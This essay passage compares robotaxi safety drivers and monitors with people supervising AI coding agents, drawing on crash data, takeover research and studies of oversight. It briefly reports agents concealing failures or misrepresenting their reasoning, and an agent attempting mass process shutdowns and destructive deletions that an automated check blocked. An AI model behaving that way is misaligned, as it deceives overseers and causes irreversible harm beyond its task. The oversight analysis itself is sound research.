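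Crash reports have the opposite bias because they omit takeovers that prevent a collision. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, observes that every takeover in Tesla's robotaxi crash reports ended in a collision of some sort.

### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a "safety monitor" in each car. The monitor sat in the driver's seat on motorway trips. On other trips, according to Electrek, the monitor sat in the passenger seat with a finger on a kill switch.

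A monitor in the passenger seat can stop the car but can't steer it. Under the definition AVSC uses, an in-vehicle test driver must be able to brake, accelerate, steer and change gear, so these monitors would not have qualified. Stopping is the right response to many errors, and it would probably have been enough in Tempe. It is less useful if the car is drifting into the path of a lorry in the next lane.

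*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 43 of the company's robotaxi crashes in the federal reports from July 2025 to September 2026. A monitor was aboard in 19 of the crashes, two of which caused injuries. The other 24 happened without a monitor, and at least one of them put someone in hospital.

When Tesla's robotaxis still carried monitors, Electrek calculated that they crashed 10 times as often as the average human driver, whose rate it put at one crash every 500,000 miles. That is about one crash every 50,000 miles for the robotaxis. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September 2026, according to Motorhead, or roughly 80,000 miles per crash. Tesla's cars appear to have crashed less often without monitors, though these figures may not be a sound basis for judging the monitors'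 work.

That comparison is weak evidence, because Tesla kept changing its software and the fleet was small when Electrek made its calculation. The figures also don't show that the cars are much worse than human drivers. Many of the crashes were trivial, including one with an SUV at 0.4 mph, and IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes go unreported.

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin without monitors on 22 January 2026. Only "a few" cars went without them at first, according to Tesla's head of AI, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Around September, Tesla also began offering public rides in the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi. By mid-November, federal records listed eight Cybercab crashes, according to Loynds. Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four, in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi,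 Utah, involved a version with a steering wheel and pedals and a person supervising. So Tesla has removed the monitors from part of its service but still relies on human supervisors elsewhere.

### Injured test drivers

Safety drivers can also be hurt by the cars they supervise. Workplace-safety records that the news site TechCrunch obtained list at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, mostly whiplash and sprains from sudden braking or swerving (Richman, 2026, *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*). Transdev, which employs testers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*.

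In one case, a Waymo unexpectedly backed up, and its spinning steering wheel caught the operator's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. AVSC suggests warning test drivers whose hands are not near the wheel, but keeping them there to take over quickly may also expose drivers to this kind of injury. In another case, the car braked so hard for children in its path that the operator needed 175 days off work. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, often for things that weren't there.

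Before the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers faced the same problem with false alarms and suppressed emergency braking for a second to avoid it. A company that lets its cars brake at once protects pedestrians better, but its test drivers are subjected to sudden braking at every false alarm until the software improves. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* links the rise in injuries to Waymo's expansion into new cities, which meant more test miles. Without mileage figures, it is impossible to tell whether the work became more dangerous or test drivers did more of it.

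### Google's commuters

Google had decided against relying on a human driver years before Tempe. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) gives the company's own account of that decision. In autumn 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees who volunteered to use them for the motorway part of their commute. They had to join the motorway themselves, settle into a lane and then switch the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that a camera was recording them.

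The volunteers liked the cars, and one said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they did not pay attention, though they had promised to. One man turned round while the car was going 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, gave reporters more detail in 2017. Videos from the tests showed people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones. "It's hard to take over because they have lost contextual awareness," he said (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*). He added that the company dropped the feature a couple of days after the napping incident. In a later interview, he recalled that Google had recruited dozens of employees with long commutes and warned them it would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules (described in Crider,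 2020).

The accounts don't match exactly. Dave dates the filmed tests to 2013 and gives a top speed of 56 mph, so they may have been a separate round of testing. Krafcik joined in 2015 and was not there for either.

Google did not publish how many volunteers looked away or for how long, and the trial had no comparison group. The published accounts include no hazards, so it is unknown whether the inattentive drivers would have missed one. Google also had a commercial reason to publicize the trial, because by 2017 it was competing with carmakers that sold driver assistance. Still, some volunteers stopped watching the road within weeks, even though they had clear instructions, had signed a promise, were on camera and risked losing the car. Safety drivers work under similar rules, so the trial is a reason to doubt that rules and a camera are enough unless someone monitors the camera and responds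 in real time.

Google drew a broader conclusion than the trial supports. The volunteers had the task of a Level 2 driver, but Krafcik said the company had also rejected systems that ask the driver to take over when an alert sounds. The trial did not test such a Level 3 system. For that decision, the company cited other research, including a government-funded study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. Later experiments suggest that most drivers can answer a well-timed request, so the case for dropping Level 3 was weaker than the case for dropping Level 2. Google could reasonably drop both, because a driverless taxi was worth more to it than either.

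### Answering a question and preventing a crash

A driverless car may still get help from a person. Waymo has a team that can assist its cars remotely, but as of 2020 the team could not drive them. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* states that the car makes every driving decision on the road.

SAE International makes the same distinction, as Motorhead explains, between remote assistance, in which a person advises the system, and remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. Remote assistance is much easier to do safely. Suppose a car stops behind a delivery van and can't determine whether the van is parked or waiting in traffic. It sends the question to an assistant, who looks at the camera images and replies that the van is parked. The car then decides when it is safe to go round. If the assistant takes a minute to answer,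 the delay annoys the passengers and the drivers behind but puts nobody in immediate danger.

The car's request for help resembles a takeover request with no fixed time budget. The car detects the problem itself and reaches a safe state before sending the request, so the assistant doesn't have to watch the road beforehand. One assistant can serve many cars, as long as few need help at the same time. A wrong answer from the assistant could still cause an accident if the car fails to check it.

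A remote operator expected to prevent crashes would have a harder job than Vasquez had. The operator would need to watch the video constantly and notice errors unprompted, without feeling the car move. The connection would also add a delay. If video and commands took half a second in total, a car at 45 mph would travel another 10 metres before the operator's braking had any effect.

Tesla's remote operators sometimes drive the cars. Motorhead found five crashes that happened while one was driving. In four of them, the robotaxi had already stopped or could not continue by itself, so the operator was moving a stuck car rather than preventing an imminent collision. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a crash from July 2025, in which a safety monitor asked for help and the remote operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. The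 monitor was behind the wheel throughout. Both people were in a position to stop the car, but neither did so before it hit the fence, perhaps because each could assume that the other was in charge.

Motorhead found no crash involving a remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. That fits Waymo's description of its system, although a report might not mention that a remote assistant had given the car bad advice just before the crash.

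A major weakness of remote assistance is that the car must detect when it needs help. If it wrongly identifies a closed lane as open, it drives on without requesting help, and no safety driver is on board to notice the error.

### Waymo's record without a driver

In February 2026, David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver (Fortune, 2026). The IIHS study in July largely answered that question for Waymo, whose driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places.

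| | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
| --- | --- |
| All four cities | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (few miles) | 4% higher |
| Injury crashes, all cities | 81% lower |

The overall figure rests on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The researchers also had to judge from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police, which adds uncertainty. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or on the phone, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

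Waymo's own analysis covers far more driving, with similar results. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Other drivers seem to cause many of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag went off. Many involved serious mistakes by someone else. In one, a pickup driver lost control and went through a railing.

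Crash rates don't capture every kind of failure. By late July 2026 Waymo had recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis because they could drive into construction zones on freeways. The problem came back in the autumn when, according to Fortune, several cars entered a closed construction area and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but continued to operate on city streets.

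Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, but people may be working in a closed lane. A safety driver is there to catch silent failures like these, and an attentive one would easily have noticed a row of cones and a police car. Removing the driver gives up that protection, though safety also no longer depends on the driver paying attention. Waymo's crash record suggests that this has been a good trade on city streets, but the IIHS study contains hardly any evidence about freeways, where Waymo was not yet offering rides.

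### Carmakers drop Level 3

Carmakers turned away from Level 3 later, and for different reasons. Mercedes-Benz and BMW were the first to sell it in Europe, and both have now withdrawn it. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported in February that Mercedes was shelving Drive Pilot and that BMW would drop Personal Pilot L3 from the updated 7 Series in April. In November, *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, an article in the German trade magazine Autohaus, still described both companies as out of Level 3 for the time being.

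| System | Where it worked | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Motorways, up to 95 km/h; in the US, up to 40 mph on parts of the network in California and Nevada | Paused |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Motorways, up to 60 km/h, not in rain or roadworks | Withdrawn |
| Stellantis STLA AutoDrive | Ready in 2025 but never sold | Shelved |
| Arcfox Alpha S, China | Set routes, up to 80 km/h | Approved, in a pilot fleet |
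| Deepal SL03, China | Set routes in heavy traffic, up to 50 km/h | Approved, in a pilot fleet |

BMWBlog quotes BMW as having realised that demand "was not at a stage where we could be profitable". The option cost German buyers between €5,000 and €6,000, depending on the report, and was useful mainly in traffic jams. Mercedes's American customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year to use it. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the pause to high costs and limited benefit. Stellantis had similar concerns about cost and demand, and also cited technical difficulties, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese news report.

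China is slowly moving the other way. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the government approved the country's first two Level 3 models in December 2025, and that the Arcfox fleet had driven more than 150,000 km by mid-October 2026. Private buyers can't get either car yet, and the public can only hail one on the approved routes, according to *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (AI透视镜, 2026). This source is an automatically generated summary, so it needs some caution. The two Chinese speed limits also come from it.

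None of these companies cited drivers' failure to take over as a reason for withdrawing, so the withdrawals are not evidence that people can't respond to a takeover request. But the need for a takeover probably raised the cost. A car that lets its driver read has to stay safe until the driver responds, which requires extra sensors and backup systems, and the manufacturer takes on more of the legal risk while the driver isn't watching the road. The international rules now allow speeds up to 130 km/h, but neither German company sold a system that worked above 95 km/h.

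Both are replacing Level 3 with more capable Level 2 systems. BMW's costs €1,450 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, provided they keep watching the road. It is cheaper than Level 3 and works in far more places. But drivers who could once answer email in a traffic jam at 60 km/h until the car signalled them to take over must now supervise it at more than twice that speed, and may get no signal if it makes a mistake. Far more drivers supervise Level 2 systems than ever used Level 3. In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars had Level 2 functions by July 2026.

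## What the driving evidence implies for other fast automated systems

Programmers who use AI agents have a job rather like a safety driver's. An AI agent is a program that acts on its own to complete a task, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. The programmer assigns the task and has to step in if the agent does something wrong.

Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks cars show what to expect from other AI. In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she wrote that engineers can't foresee all the ways AI will fail. Her example is phantom braking, in which cars from many manufacturers brake hard for no obvious reason. She also argued that language models lack judgement when information is missing. They have become much more capable since then, but that doesn't make their failures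 easier for a supervisor to catch, because more capable systems fail less often and people are worse at catching rare failures.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) draw a more hopeful comparison. They want agents to gain autonomy in stages, with validation along the way, as in the development of automated driving. This approach makes sense, but the middle stages can be the most dangerous for a supervised system.

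### Four conditions for a human fallback

Whether a lesson about cars applies to agents depends on what a human fallback needs in order to work. A person can prevent a harm only if all of these hold:

1. The person can notice the failure.
2. The harm takes longer to become irreversible than the person takes to notice, understand and act.
3. The person has the skill and the authority to act.
4. The action leads to a safe state.

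The second condition is a sum:

time until irreversible harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

The time to act includes the time the action takes to work, such as the roughly 2 seconds a car needs to stop from 44 mph. Understanding is a separate step because people can see a hazard without recognising that the automation has failed. For example, a driver may watch a garbage bag come closer and wrongly expect the car to steer round it.

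The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, uses a similar list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its four conditions, taken from Sterz and colleagues, are a way to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer is really trying to prevent harm. The list omits time, although the EDPS separately tells organisations to allow enough of it. This approach may suit decisions about welfare benefits, where an office can create more time by hiring staff, but nobody can give a driver more time once a pedestrian is in the road.

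The third condition can fail even when the person has formal authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that got different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In September 2026, Uber launched a robotaxi service in London with 15 vehicles and human safety drivers. An article from Bangor University raises a concern about what will happen to those drivers' skills if they mostly observe.

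The fourth condition is complicated because stopping is not always safe. Cummings describes a Cruise robotaxi that braked in the middle of a left turn and was hit by an oncoming car. In another incident, 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's operations centre and blocked a road.

### A warning, a silent failure and a fast agent

Suppose a coding agent is tidying a company's storage. It mistakes the live customer database for an old test copy and deletes it in 0.4 seconds, and the company has no backup. The table compares this hypothetical case with the two driving tasks.

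| | Announced Level 3 handover | Silent failure in a test car | Agent deletes a database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the person notice? | Yes, from the takeover request | Only by watching the road and recognising the error | Only afterwards |
| Is there time? | Usually, as the car normally keeps driving for about 10 s | Sometimes; an attentive operator in Tempe had 2 to 4 s | No |
| Does the person have skill and authority? | Usually | Usually | Yes, but too late |
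| Does the action lead to a safe state? | Yes, manual driving or a stop | Usually, by braking | No, stopping the agent doesn't restore the data |

The Level 3 handover usually meets all four conditions, but not when the automation breaks down suddenly or the driver is asleep. The silent failure meets them only if the safety driver is already watching and quickly realises that the car won't brake.

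The programmer can't prevent the deletion even by watching the screen constantly, and better training or stricter rules would not help. The fastest average takeover time in the driving experiments was 0.69 seconds, and those drivers did not have to read a command first.

Two changes to the example would make a large difference. If the agent has to ask before deleting anything, the database is safe until the programmer answers, however long that takes. But the programmer still has to spot the wrong database name in a prompt that may look like the previous fifty. If the company keeps deleted data for 30 days, the harm becomes irreversible after 30 days instead of 0.4 seconds, and someone will probably notice before then.

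### How closely people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People who had used it about 10 times interrupted 5% of its turns, a turn being a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops. More experienced users interrupted about 9%. New users let the agent run without approving any actions manually in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions.

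Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong, and argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". That may describe many experienced users, but interruption counts, like disengagement counts, leave out errors that nobody noticed. Many interruptions also had little to do with errors. By Claude's own classification, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

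Approval counts are also hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so a user who read each one carefully would approve nearly all of them too.

In a more informative test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. The testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6%). They rejected it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests.

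This looks like a vigilance decrement, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because 83% of testers already missed the command early on. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which could have made them careless. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing the permission requests with an automated check.

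Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, who had no such product to promote, studied supervision in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They gave 36 programmers six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed the supplied tests, with a comment that revealed the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the tests but had a defect. The researchers told the programmers that the tests covered only basic functions.

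Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually done some checking:

| What participants did | Silent defects |
| --- | --- |
| Started the task | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
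| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two in different ways. The largest loss came when participants chose what to check. In one task, for example, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

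Participants moved on when the tests passed and they were satisfied, so they generally had time to find the defect, but they failed to notice it. They dealt with visible failures much more readily, as drivers do with takeover requests, although this comparison overstates their performance because the comment told them what was wrong and they could not continue until the code passed.

### Where software is easier to supervise

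A supervisor can often pause a software agent between two steps without putting anyone in danger, whereas a moving car needs time and road to stop. An unnecessary pause also does little harm, while sudden braking can injure the people in the car, so an agent's supervisor has less reason than a safety driver to delay intervening.

Much of what agents do is also reversible. Anthropic sampled almost a million actions by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about 8 of every 1,000 actions would be irreversible. A supervisor could concentrate on those 8, but only if the software identified them in advance. The estimate comes from Claude's reading of individual actions, and Anthropic had little information about what happened afterwards.

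Restoring a system does not always undo the consequences outside it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as a separate kind of failure. If an agent sets the wrong prices in an online shop, a programmer can restore the old ones in a second, but some customers may already have bought at the wrong price.

Several people can share the supervision of software, while a car has one steering wheel. The benefit depends on whether they miss different things. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the silent defect 8% of the time in the hardest task and 75% of the time in the easiest. Two people working independently at those rates would catch:

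hardest task: 1 − 0.92² ≈ 15%

easiest task: 1 − 0.25² ≈ 94%

Even with a second reviewer, most of the hardest defects remain. Each reviewer may also check less carefully because the other is there, much as Tesla's safety monitor and remote operator both let a robotaxi hit a fence.

### Where software is harder to supervise

A safety driver can look through the windscreen and see a pedestrian whether or not the car has detected her, so the driver has evidence that does not come from the software. An agent's supervisor often has only the agent's code and its account of what it did. A wrong line of code can look just like a right one, and the agent may repeat its original mistake when asked to check its work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their reasoning or conceal failures in their reports.

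A car can also hit only what is in front of it, while an agent can affect thousands of things with one command. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check blocked the commands. A person approving them would have seen a few lines of text, without the visible signs of danger that a driver gets from the road.

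Mitchell and colleagues add that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can properly review them. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will often come back to finished work.

Nearly every safety driver can drive, but people can ask AI agents for work that they could not do or judge themselves. In the study of 36 programmers, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, so knowing how to program seems to help a supervisor more than knowing how to use the tool.

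### What carries over and what does not

Some arguments that apply lessons from cars to AI rely too heavily on the Tempe crash. The operator started streaming a show before the car reached a public road. Yet Harvard's JOLT Digest, a law publication, presents her streaming as an example of the vigilance decrement, and an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine suggests that almost 20 minutes of automated driving was enough to make her complacent.

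The experiments are better evidence. The weakness appeared in settings as different as Mackworth's clock, the flight simulation and Volvo's test track, so it probably extends to people supervising agents. This is still an inference, because neither study of coding agents varied how often the agent failed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a third of the tasks had silent defects, far more than most programmers would expect from a good agent.

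One result from that study suggests that attention may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

The time limits used in driving do not carry over to other systems. The 7-second budget in experiments and the 10-second wait in the UN regulation reflect how fast cars travel and brake, and how long drivers need to look up and get their hands back on the wheel. Programmers who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. The 10.8 minutes includes the repair, not just the time needed to notice the defect. Even so, 10 seconds would clearly be far too short for approving a code change, though it might be plenty for checking the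 address on an email.

A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee made a similar comparison, recorded by openparliament.ca. They used "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person reviews for three to five seconds, and said that the operator of a self-driving car also needs enough time to stop it. Designers of other automated systems can use the methods of takeover research even if its numbers don't apply. They can measure the slowest people as well as the average, test with unexpected failures, and judge the outcome instead of the speed of the response.

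### Whether a poor supervisor is better than none

Someone could accept all of this and still want a person in charge, because catching 14% of dangerous commands is better than catching none. That is true if nothing else changes. Suppose that a supervisor catches 14% of failures and an automatic safeguard catches half of them, and that the two work independently:

| Protection | Uncaught failures in every 100 |
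| --- | --- |
| None | 100 |
| Supervisor only | 86 |
| Automatic safeguard only | 50 |
| Both | 43 |

Adding the supervisor to the safeguard reduces uncaught failures from 50 to 43. But if the designers remove the safeguard because they have a supervisor, uncaught failures rise from 50 to 86. Replacing the safeguard with a supervisor increases uncaught failures whenever the safeguard catches more failures than the supervisor does.

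Even the improvement to 43 may be optimistic, because people and automatic checks can miss the same things. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, although they caught 13.6% overall. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Catching those 6 could still matter if one would have destroyed something valuable, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes. A person examining one important change may also do much better than one clicking through dozens of requests.

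Uber made a similar bad exchange when it switched off Volvo's automatic braking and relied on the operator instead. Uber solved the radar conflict behind that decision within nine months of the crash, so having someone in the driver's seat may have made the conflict seem less urgent before the crash.

The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its errors. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. The system's providers assumed that oncologists would notice, but many oncologists lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required of them, and that the policies create a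 false sense of security and shift blame to the operators. These cases and arguments show how a human supervisor can take the place of other safeguards, but they don't measure how often this happens.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Among other things, providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is probably a weak remedy, since 16 of Victor's 60 trained drivers hit an object on the road even though they knew that their car did not detect such objects.

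The article in The Parliament Magazine proposed a stronger requirement, that randomised trials establish whether people can successfully oversee a particular high-risk system. Such trials are much easier to run for software than for safety drivers in real traffic. Anthropic, for example, only had to change the words on the screen to measure what share of dangerous commands its testers missed.
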